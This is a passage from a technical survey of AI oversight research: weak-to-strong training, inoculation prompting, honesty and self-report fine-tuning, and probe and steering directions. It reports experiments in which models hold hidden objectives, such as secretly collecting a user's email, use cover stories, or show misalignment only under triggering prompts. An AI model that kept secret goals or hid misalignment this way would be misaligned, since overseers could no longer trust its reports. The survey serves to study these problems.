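In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) separated the mistakes students copy from their supervisors from those they make because a question is hard. They trained students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, using a version of the confidence term, and averaged the results over 15 tasks. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the students were right 71.9% of the time, so they repeated about 28% of the mistakes that correct labels would have prevented.

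On questions that only the supervisor got right, the students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the students gained from the supervisor. Some of it may be chance, since two training runs of the same model rarely make exactly the same mistakes. But to the extent that the students did learn these answers from the supervisor, a correct answer after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model represented that answer beforehand.

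### Which mistakes the student inherits

Equally accurate labels can teach a model very different things, depending on whether it can predict their errors. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues trained a student linear probe on labels from a supervisor probe. The supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the labels exactly, and it ended up hardly more accurate than they were. When they instead flipped the same share of labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels because it could not predict which ones were wrong.

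They also tested what happens when imitation is very easy by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term. Training on these labels taught the models to repeat the verdict, even though they could do much better on the same questions without it.

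Language models learn from human text, so they may find human opinions easy to predict. A small model's mistakes are less familiar to them, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have made their main results too optimistic.

A later theoretical paper, *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), argues that a student reproduces only those of its supervisor's errors that fall within the main directions of the student's own representation. The student may fit other errors in the training data, but this does little harm on new examples.

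Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version for a simple kind of linear student. They split the supervisor's error *e* into a part *Pe* that the student can represent and a part *Qe* that it can't. The average squared errors are then

- supervisor: *‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²*
- student: *A + ‖Pe‖²*

where *A* is the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student therefore beats its supervisor if *‖Qe‖²* is larger than *A*. In one of their examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The difference is whether the largest part of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent.

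Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data, however much there is, may not reveal which case applies. They construct two situations with the same inputs and the same supervisor labels but different correct answers. Training on those labels produces a model that is better than the supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. Telling the two situations apart requires some correct labels.

Experiments by Goel and colleagues fit this account. The more similar the student's and supervisor's mistakes were before training, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) derives a related result about features that merely accompany the right answer in the training data. The student inherits less of the error these features cause when the two models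 encode them differently. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so supervising one capable model with another may become less effective.

The number of labels matters too. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear models in which the student has the same capacity as its teacher and trains until it fits every label. The student can still beat the teacher, but often only with an intermediate number of labels. With too few, it learns too little about the task, and with too many it also learns the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues likewise expect that a student given unlimited labels would imitate its teacher perfectly.

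The students learned whichever pattern was easier for them to represent from a limited number of labels. In these experiments, that pattern was usually closer to the truth than to the supervisor's mistakes, but the results don't suggest that fine-tuning generally teaches models the truth.

### Truth in the activations after training on wrong labels

A fine-tuned model that repeats its supervisor's mistakes may still represent the correct answers. Burns and colleagues tested this by training probes on the last layer's activations, using correct labels:

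| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original model | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, then a probe | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels, no probe | 82% |

Fine-tuning on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier to read with a probe. The probe was also more accurate than the fine-tuned model's own answers, so a researcher who only asked the model would have underestimated what it represented. But Burns and colleagues probed only the last layer, so training may have just moved information there that was already readable in earlier layers.

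*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect of training on wrong answers. Before fine-tuning, the best probes separated honest from dishonest conditions with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.84, depending on the model. Fine-tuning raised this by 0.16 to 0.28 in five models. The paper cautions that the probes may be detecting traces of the fine-tuning rather than a stronger representation of honesty. Post-training can also have the opposite effect. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes detected sycophantic lies less well in chat models than in base models.

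### The same answers with a different training prompt

The same answers can teach a model different things depending on the prompt that precedes them in training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) rewrote correct answers to maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from this data and also used them for unrelated requests.

They then repeated the training with the same questions and answers, but began each example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction for testing, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When they instead trained with an instruction about capitals and removed it for testing, the model spoke Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

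The two habits occurred together in every example, so this is a case of aliasing. Tan and colleagues separated them without adding any examples that showed one habit without the other. The method also worked when the habits never occurred together. A model trained on an equal mix of Spanish and French answers used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the instruction to only the Spanish training examples, the model reliably answered in French.

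Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, which leaves less pressure on training to change the model's general behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula. Let *π(y | C)* be the probability of answer *y* in context *C* before training, and *q(y)* the probability that training aims for. The reward that training implicitly gives the answer is, up to a constant,

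*β log [q(y) / π(y | C)]*

where *β* sets the scale. If a prompt makes the answer more probable from the start, this quantity shrinks, and there is less left for training to change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training is meant to raise the probability of answering in Spanish to 0.99. Without the instruction, the original model answers in Spanish with probability 0.001, so with *β* = 1 the reward is log(0.99/0.001) ≈ 6.9. With the instruction, the probability is already 0.5, so the reward is only log(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.7. The instruction doesn't change the probability of capitals, so training still has to teach them.

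Several controls support this explanation. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code can make it express hostile views on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced the effect by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. A prompt that described the errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not.

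In another test, a model first learned that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob." then worked about as well as the explicit instruction to speak Spanish, so a prompt's effect depends on what the model associates with it. The paper doesn't fully explain why "You are Alice." had a weaker effect.

Wichers and colleagues developed the same method independently, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They found that the more strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training, the less of it the model learns. A prompt that brings out more of the trait than the training answers contain can reduce the trait below its original level.

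The model may still have learned the suppressed behaviour, though. Tan and colleagues could still bring it out with other prompts at test time. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The models seemed aligned in standard tests, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the test prompt had a similar educational framing.

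The trigger can also depend more on wording than on meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models to associate bad behaviour with an invented word for a quarantine setting. Prompts that negated the training prompt often still triggered the behaviour, though how strongly varied widely between training runs.

For factual labels, this suggests asking the model during training to answer as the supervisor would, so that the supervisor's mistakes are less surprising. Tan and colleagues' experiments covered languages, styles and harmful behaviour, so they don't show whether the model would report honestly once the instruction is removed. Even if it did, it might go back to simulating the supervisor whenever a prompt resembled the one used in training.

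### Training a model to admit its mistakes

Developers can also train a model to report honestly on itself. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) call their version self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and made a short conversation for each of the 770 answers. In each conversation, the assistant gives the answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's turns, so the model also learned to make mistakes on such questions.

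They then tested the model in four long tasks with a hidden objective. In one, the model acts as a tutor, but its system prompt also tells it to get the user's email address and keep this goal secret. After the task, an interrogator asks whether it has any hidden goals. In a control condition, the model has only the ordinary task.

Li and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are correct. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden objective and scored 0, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.98 on average. In a longer interrogation, the fine-tuned model revealed 28 to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none.

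The fine-tuned model falsely confessed in at most 1% of control cases, whereas a model that had only learned the style of a confession would confess whether or not it had anything to hide. It also disclosed specific details, which a general habit of saying "no, that was false" wouldn't supply. Li and colleagues then gave the model a harmless cover story to use if it revealed that it had a second goal. The share of true details it revealed didn't change in three of the four tasks.

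Two further controls varied the training data. The first kept the wrong answers in the conversations but trained the model only on the admissions. The model then revealed no details in any task, and detection fell sharply in two of them. Learning to say that an earlier answer was false is therefore not enough. In the second control, a system prompt told the model to answer falsely, which made the mistakes more like its own, and results partly recovered.

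The second control separated truth from the model's belief. Li and colleagues chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. One dataset trained the model to call its usual answer false and the correct answer true. The other reversed these judgements to match what the model apparently believed. Training on admissions that matched the truth produced little honesty about hidden objectives, while training on admissions that matched the model's belief restored much of it. The result of this disagreement test favours "believed by the model" over "true".

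The model may simply have become less obedient. Confessing means breaking an instruction to keep the objective secret, and self-report fine-tuning reduced compliance with system prompts from 72% to 61% in a separate test. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the training on wrong answers. The admissions-only version left out that training too, so it can't separate honesty from disobedience. The comparison between truth and belief is more informative. Both datasets contain the same first answers and differ only in the judgements about them, so lower obedience alone would not explain why one worked so much better than the other.

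The test also doesn't show whether the model can report on anything outside its context. The hidden objective is written in the system prompt, much as the secret bit is written in the prompt in Jayabahu's game. When Li and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model transcripts of the original GPT-4.1's work, it could still detect most hidden objectives, though it revealed fewer details and the cover story became effective. The model may therefore be reading the objective from the text. Li and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to objectives that a model acquires through training.

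### Training on what a model leaves unsaid

If training a model to make honest admissions about simple facts can also make it more honest about hidden objectives, training it to contradict its own knowledge might spread dishonesty. Researchers tested this in 2026 with blog posts whose authors' gender was recorded. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to argue for each author's gender and give a final answer, and it was wrong on 29% of 400 posts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on its own arguments, some ending in the right answer and some in the wrong one. In one comparison, the arguments were identical and only the final answer differed.

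Fine-tuning on right answers and on wrong answers had almost the same effect on unrelated tests of honesty. On questions about topics censored in China, for example, all four fine-tuned versions followed the government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model. The change therefore came from the additional training rather than from whether the answers were true. There was also no significant difference between training on replies that openly mentioned something the model had inferred about the user, such as that they were a teenager, and training on replies that hid it.

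One explanation is that the model didn't know the answers were wrong, so it learned a mistaken rule about writing style rather than a habit of lying. The researchers therefore selected 34 persuasive but wrong arguments and trained a probe on activations from before the model began to reason. The probe recovered the author's actual gender in 74% of these cases. Training on these examples made the model's answers about censored topics slightly less honest but had no effect on lying under pressure in the MASK benchmark. This is weak evidence that training on known falsehoods is harmless, because there were few examples and the probe gave no sign in about a quarter of them that the model knew the correct answer.

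These examples also never include a question about whether the model has told the truth, whereas every conversation in self-report fine-tuning does. That may be why one kind of training generalized so much further than the other, although the models and tests differed too.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tried to make models disclose information that they normally withhold. It fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on several datasets meant to encourage honesty, including conversations in which the assistant honestly answers a question about its previous reply. As a control, it used Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses. Alpaca also produced high honesty scores, even after the researchers regenerated its responses with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 to avoid training on answers from Western models. The researchers suggest that ordinary chat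 data may encourage honesty. Alternatively, further training of almost any kind may weaken the tendency to withhold information, as the results with blog posts suggest. In either case, more disclosure after honesty training doesn't show that the model learned to report what it believes.

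## Whether the direction that detects a concept is the one that changes behaviour

The best direction for detecting a concept is usually not the best one for changing behaviour, even when both concern the same concept. A researcher who has trained a probe can also steer with its direction. If this has little effect on behaviour, the probe may still have found the right concept, and the model may still use it.

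To separate two classes well, a probe must cancel out other variation in the activations. Steering doesn't need to, because it only has to move an activation to where the model behaves differently.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the difference for brain recordings. Suppose one channel records a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the signal, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The second channel gets as much weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter. They use the term pattern for how strongly the signal appears in each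 channel, which here is (1, 0).

### From the classifier back to the mean difference

Let *Δμ* be the mean difference and *Σ* the covariance within each class. If both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance, the best linear classifier is the linear discriminant, *w = Σ⁻¹Δμ*. Its pattern is the covariance between each component of the activation and the probe's score, which is *Σₕw*. Here *Σₕ* is the covariance of all the activations taken together, so it includes the gap between the classes as well as the variation within them. If *π* is the share of true statements,

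*Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π) Δμ Δμᵀ*

Inserting *w = Σ⁻¹Δμ* gives

*Σₕw = [1 + π(1 − π) Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ] Δμ*

The expression in brackets is a single number. Multiplying the classifier by the covariance therefore gives back the mean difference, apart from its length.

A numerical example from Haufe and colleagues also applies to activations with two components. The average activation is (1.5, 0) for true statements and (−1.5, 0) for false ones, so *Δμ* = (3, 0). Within each class, the components have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The discriminant is then proportional to (1, 2), which gives the second component twice the weight of the first, although the classes don't differ in the second component. Because the two components are correlated within each class, the second helps cancel noise in the first. The discriminant therefore has an AUROC above 0.999, compared with 0.98 for the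 mean difference. Multiplying (1, 2) by the within-class covariance gives (0.42, 0), which points in the same direction as *Δμ*.

Now suppose a researcher steers the average false statement with a vector of length 3.

| | Along the mean difference | Along the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Vector added | (3, 0) | (1.34, 2.68) |
| New activation | (1.5, 0) | (−0.16, 2.68) |
| Score on the classifier (1, 2) | 1.5 | 5.2 |

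The first vector moves the activation exactly to the average activation for true statements. The second vector raises the classifier's score much more, but it leaves the first component near the midpoint between the classes and pushes the second component about seven standard deviations from its usual value. Ordinary text would rarely or never produce such an activation, so there is little reason to expect later layers to treat it as a true statement.

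The derivation describes how activations differ but doesn't cover how those differences affect later layers. The mean difference also includes any other feature that accompanies the label, such as the supervisor's verdict in the earlier two-feature example. The mean difference is a reasonable first choice for steering, but only experiments can show whether it works better than the alternatives.

### A family of directions

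Marks and Tegmark compared only two kinds of direction, logistic regression and the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between a discriminant and the mean difference:

*w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ*

*I* is the identity matrix, and a larger *λ* makes the direction adjust less for the covariance. In the two-component example, the formula gives (1, 0.3/(0.15 + *λ*)). At *λ* = 0 this is the discriminant, (1, 2). When *λ* equals the average variance of the components, 0.585, it is about (1, 0.41), and at ten times that value it is (1, 0.05), almost the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker write *τ* for the average variance and measure *λ* in multiples of it. With real activations they can't set *λ* to 0, because they have fewer examples than dimensions, so *Σ* has no inverse.

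The experiments used three post-trained models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truth, the labelled texts were TruthfulQA questions with true or false answers, and the steering effect was the increase in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, the labelled texts were Yelp reviews, and the steering effect was the change in the odds of words like "great" against words like "terrible" after "Overall, the experience was".

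Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so a fair comparison has to control for strength. Sadeghi and Becker applied each direction at several strengths and measured how much it changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. They then compared all the directions at strengths that changed these predictions by the same amount.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes had *λ* close to *τ*, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best with *λ* between 10*τ* and 316*τ*, where the direction is much nearer the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference hardly detected either concept (AUROC 0.60 for truth and 0.63 for sentiment), yet adding it changed the model's answers.

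Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the range of good steering directions lay further towards the mean difference than the range of good probes, though the two ranges overlapped in four of those cases. The exception was truth at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer the model at all.

Most of this can be explained if behaviour responds only to the part of the push that lies along the mean difference. A direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with the mean difference, and can be 1.4 times as strong for the same side effect, should then have 0.3 · 1.4 = 42% of the mean difference's effect. These predictions correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects across the family, but they were too low for Gemma. At *λ = τ*, the predicted effect for truth was 33% and the measured effect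 was 64%, so something perpendicular to the mean difference also influences Gemma's answers.

### What depends on the set-up

The best steering direction depends on details of the experiment. In Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment experiment, a direction between the two ends initially steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When they used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

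The table gives the steering effect at *λ = τ*, close to the best probe, as a share of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept and model | Original texts | Same texts for probing and steering |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, LLaMA | 21% | 29% |
| Truth, Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truth, Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% |

The 130% figure arose mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect in Gemma by about two thirds. Steering still worked best at a larger *λ* than probing did, but the mean difference was no longer a good choice.

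They also tried rotating the activation towards a direction instead of adding the direction to it. Rotation reached the same level of side effect in four of the six combinations, and in those four, steering again worked better with directions nearer the mean difference. Intermediate directions beat the mean difference by 73% for truth in LLaMA and 40% in Qwen. That comparison isn't quite fair, because for these directions the procedure rotated activations more strongly on the test questions than on neutral text.

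These effects are changes in probability and may be too small to change the model's answer. All the evidence on truth comes from TruthfulQA.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

In a third experiment, Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 factual questions, many of them obscure, and collected six answers to each. They labelled a question "unknown" if none of the six was correct. Adding the mean difference for this label made the models say "I don't know" more often, but mainly where they had been unsure. These replies rose by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma for wrong answers that the models rarely repeated, but by only 5, 4 and 2 points for wrong answers that they nearly always repeated.

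Here the probe's direction steered almost as well as the mean difference in Qwen (28 points against 30) and equally well in Gemma (18 each). The gap was larger in LLaMA (32 against 44). So for some concepts, the best probe's direction can also be good for steering.

But "unknown" may be the wrong name for this concept. The models had declined to answer 68 to 92% of the questions labelled "unknown", so the mean difference mostly separates questions a model will decline from questions it will answer correctly. A direction for being about to say "I don't know" would fit these results at least as well as one for missing knowledge.

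### Invented countries

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Gemma 2 2B made up an answer to about 70% of them. They built two directions for detecting invented names. The first was the difference between the mean activations for invented and real names. The second came from the model's output layer, which has a vector for every word in the vocabulary. They averaged the vectors for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "Paris".

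Two directions, a mean difference and one built from the output layer, each separated invented from real names almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. A third direction, for refusing to answer, also came from the output layer and contrasted words like "No" and "cannot" with words like "The" and "Yes". Its cosine was 0.12 with the output-layer detector and −0.06 with the mean difference.

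Adding the mean difference made the model refuse less often, so it invented more answers. Adding the second detector reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. The first result seems to contradict Sadeghi and Becker, whose mean differences generally steered in the intended direction. However, their labels and their measure of behaviour both concerned whether answers were true, while Galeone and colleagues labelled questions by whether a name was real and then measured refusals. If a model usually makes up a capital for an invented country, we have no reason to expect "this name is invented" to lead to a refusal. The low cosines may therefore come from comparing two concepts, so they are weak evidence about whether the same direction detects and controls a single concept.

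Galeone and colleagues then rotated the second detector by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. Steering along the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one mistaken refusal among 55 real questions. It isn't clear that the rotation caused these increases, because the researchers compared the final version only with no steering. In a preliminary test on 20 easier inventions, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave refusal rates of 80 to 90%.

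They had hoped the cosine would predict whether a behaviour can be steered, but concluded that it doesn't. Across four models, the cosine between the second detector and the refusal direction was always between 0.12 and 0.20. Yet the smallest of these models, Llama 3.2 1B, refused every invented name without steering, while Gemma usually made something up. The cosine was also low for a behaviour that is easy to steer. One direction from the output layer both detected whether Gemma would put its output in a code block and, when added, stopped it from doing so in every test, but a mean difference for the same behaviour was nearly perpendicular to that direction. The samples were small, mostly 20 to 55 questions per condition.

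### Accurate probes that steer badly

Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) had already found the mismatch in a broader comparison, *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*. They used logistic regression, the mean difference and PCA to train probes for truthfulness, humour, creativity, quality and appropriateness in four 7-billion-parameter models, then steered with each probe's direction. They scored the steering by dividing the change in behaviour by the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

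More accurate probes were clearly better for steering only for truthfulness. For the other concepts, the relationship was weak or absent. The result for truthfulness is surprising because Sadeghi and Becker found their clearest mismatch for truth. Much of the relationship for truthfulness may come from PCA, which steered it poorly in every model. Of the other two methods, the mean difference steered truthfulness better in two models and logistic regression did in the other two.

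A reply counted as appropriate if it complied with a harmless request or refused a toxic one. Logistic regression detected whether a reply was appropriate with about 90% accuracy in the later layers of Llama-2-chat. But steering made the models comply more or refuse more whatever the request, rather than making them more discerning.

One likely reason is that the steering vector is the same for every request. Replying appropriately means complying more with harmless requests and less with toxic ones, and a constant push towards compliance can't do both. A probe avoids this problem because it scores an activation that already combines the request and the reply. In this case, the direction that detected appropriateness controlled compliance instead when it was used for steering.

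### Carrying directions into another model

Probes and steering vectors also need different adjustments when a researcher transfers them to another model. Suppose models A and B compute the same things, but the first component of every activation is ten times as large in B. A steering vector of (1, 1) in A must become (10, 1) in B to have the same effect, while a probe of (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same output. Both then work as before, but the cosine similarity between them has fallen from 1 to 0.20.

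Sadeghi and Becker followed the same logic with their three models. On neutral texts, they fitted linear maps that predict one model's activations from another's. They sent steering vectors forward through the map from A to B. For a probe *w*, they used the map in the other direction, *h_A ≈ Mh_B + b*, which gives

*w · h_A ≈ (Mᵀw) · h_B + w · b*

so the probe in B is *Mᵀw*. When they transferred probes into Gemma by the rule for steering vectors instead, the probes kept at most 17% of their performance above chance.

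With the right rule, transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of B's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 comparisons they kept a smaller share than the probes did. This gap is partly due to AUROC changing little near its maximum. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes kept 65 to 79%, and they kept a larger share than the mean differences in 9 of 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

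Sentiment mean differences transferred into Gemma steered it 72% and 70% as strongly as its own mean difference did. Their cosines with Gemma's own were only −0.17 and −0.02, which would normally suggest unrelated directions. Most of Gemma's own mean difference seems to lie along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so a vector can point in a different direction and still change sentiment in the right way.

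### An inner product that aligns reading and steering

If a change of scale can reduce a cosine from 1 to 0.20, we need a reason to prefer one scale over another. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the idea that models represent concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If we treat models A and B as the same representation, we can't also treat the ordinary cosine between a probe and a steering vector as a property of that representation.

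In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a different way to measure angles. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, they defined concepts through counterfactual changes on both the input and output sides of a model, then introduced a "causal inner product" that puts probing and steering into one geometry.

An inner product generalises the dot product by placing a matrix *M* between the two vectors, *⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv*. A probe's score can be written as

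*w · h = ⟨M⁻¹w, h⟩*

so in the new geometry, the vector that corresponds to the probe is *M⁻¹w* instead of *w*. If we choose *M = Σ⁻¹*, this vector is *Σw*. In the two-component example, it turns the classifier (1, 2) into (0.42, 0), which is parallel to the mean difference. The two directions then match, although neither the probe's scores nor the effect of steering has changed.

Park and colleagues instead choose an inner product under which concepts that don't logically interfere have perpendicular directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists what they assume: that concepts correspond to linear directions, that concepts that don't logically interfere can be changed independently, as when changing the language of a reply without changing its sentiment, and that an inner product exists that makes the directions of all such concepts perpendicular.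 A researcher studying truth and the supervisor's approval would want to test much of this rather than assume it. The fact that the two can differ logically doesn't guarantee that a model represents them in a way that lets us change one without the other.

An inner product that aligns one probe with one steering vector proves little, because one always exists if the ordinary dot product of the two is positive. A single inner product, fixed in advance, that aligned probes with steering vectors for many concepts would be much stronger evidence. Sadeghi and Becker's results concern ordinary geometry, so they don't contradict Park and colleagues. But steering adds vectors in ordinary coordinates, so anyone who steers with a probe's direction without converting it still faces the mismatch.

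### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour can't even identify a unique steering vector. Let *o(h)* be the scores that the model gives to every possible next token. For a small push,

*o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv*

where the matrix *J* records how much each score changes with each component of the activation. If *v₀* is a vector with *Jv₀ = 0*, then *J(v + v₀) = Jv*, so *v* and *v + v₀* have the same effect. The same holds for any multiple of *v₀*, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

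For example, suppose the output depends only on the sum of two components. Adding (1, 0) raises the sum by 1. Adding (−3, 3) doesn't change it, so adding (1, 0) + (−3, 3) = (−2, 3) also raises it by 1. The vectors (1, 0) and (−2, 3) have the same effect on the output, but the cosine between them is −0.55.

The proof requires some *v₀* that has no effect. Because *J* changes from prompt to prompt, the same *v₀* must have no effect on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that large models respond strongly to relatively few directions, but the models may still respond weakly to the others. In practice, the argument therefore supports near-equivalence at best.

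Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors perpendicular to *v* in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, then used classifiers to score the resulting texts for traits such as formality and truthfulness. On average, the scores differed from those with *v* alone by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But the added vectors had length 1, so they would barely change *v* if it is much longer. In another test, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise would normally shrink a difference measured in standard deviations.

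A further test used vectors perpendicular to *v* and equal to it in length, and measured the model's output scores directly. Adding such a vector changed the scores 54 to 84% as much as steering with *v* did in Llama, and 85 to 105% as much in Qwen, so the outputs were far from identical.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that replacing *v* with a random vector changed the outputs more than adding a perpendicular one did. In Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector changed the outputs 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as the replacement did. But we should expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the model responded equally to every direction, because the replacement changes the activation more. Adding a perpendicular vector moves the activation by the length of *v*. Replacing *v* removes it and adds a nearly perpendicular vector of the same length, which moves the activation about √2 times as far,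 and 1/√2 is about 0.71.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many directions a model ignores by looking for those along which activations hardly varied across 200 prompts. In Llama, they found noticeable variation along only about 60 directions. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so the other 3,897 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have seemed unused in any model of that size. Pushing activations along a direction may also have a large effect even if they rarely vary along it in ordinary text. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the ones the model ignores.

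The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the title suggests. Quite different vectors can produce texts that score similarly for a trait but differ in other ways.

### What an angle can tell us

Different probes can detect a concept equally well if they differ only along directions in which the activations don't vary. Different steering vectors can likewise change behaviour in the same way if they differ only along directions that don't affect later layers.

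Suppose a model's activations have two components. The first represents truth, and the second is always 5 and has no effect on later layers. The probe (1, 2) then ranks texts exactly by truth, and adding the steering vector (1, −2) affects later layers only through truth. Their cosine is −0.6, although both track the same concept. The direction for appropriateness is the opposite case, because the probe and the steering vector have a cosine of 1 but track different concepts. The cosine between a probe and a steering vector, whether low or high, is therefore not enough to determine whether they track the same concept.

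Even a direction that both detects truth and steers answers may not represent truth itself. Sadeghi and Becker used TruthfulQA for both their truth probes' labels and their steering test's questions. If the true answers in TruthfulQA share some other feature, such as a more cautious tone, a direction for that feature could do well at both tasks. A direction that detects truth well on varied data may also fail to steer usefully, as Ying and colleagues found with their general truth direction.

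Cases where the two concepts differ are more informative, and they can be used to test steering vectors as well as probes. On the claim about the platypus, for example, a vector for truth and one for the supervisor's approval should have opposite effects on the model's answer, whatever the angle between them.

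## Whether prompts, fine-tuning and steering reach the same internal states

Prompting, fine-tuning and steering can all make a model express the same trait, such as a preference for cats. If they do this through one concept, their effects should combine predictably and they should change activations in similar ways. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely compared steering with fine-tuning, so most of the evidence comes from comparing two methods at a time. That evidence mainly concerns personality traits rather than truth.

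### Examples as evidence and steering as a head start

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that examples in the prompt and steering both change how strongly a model believes in a latent concept, such as "I am a psychopath". "Belief" here means only the probability that the model gives to answers that fit the concept.

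In one study, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make various statements. Before each question they inserted up to 128 other questions, with answers that fitted one of five personas, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They also steered the model with the mean difference in activations between answers that fitted the persona and answers that didn't. "Yes" fitted the persona for only half of the statements, so a general tendency to agree would not have raised the score.

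Their account rests on Bayes' rule, which is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. The log-odds after the examples equal the log-odds beforehand plus the weight of the evidence. The formula has three parts:

1. The starting log-odds are *b*. This number is negative for a psychopath, because a post-trained assistant rarely talks like one.
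2. *N* examples add *γNᵖ*. Every fitting answer is evidence for the persona, but later examples count for less than earlier ones, so *p* lies between 0 and 1.
3. Steering with strength *α* adds *kα*. If the log-odds depend linearly on the activation, adding a vector changes them by the same amount whatever the text.

Together these give

*log-odds = b + kα + γNᵖ*

The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass 0, which happens at

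*N₀ = [−(b + kα) / γ]^(1/p)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* = −4, *k* = 1, *γ* = 1 and *p* = ½. Then *N₀* = (4 − *α*)².

| Steering strength | Examples needed to reach 50% | Probability after nine examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25 | 12% |
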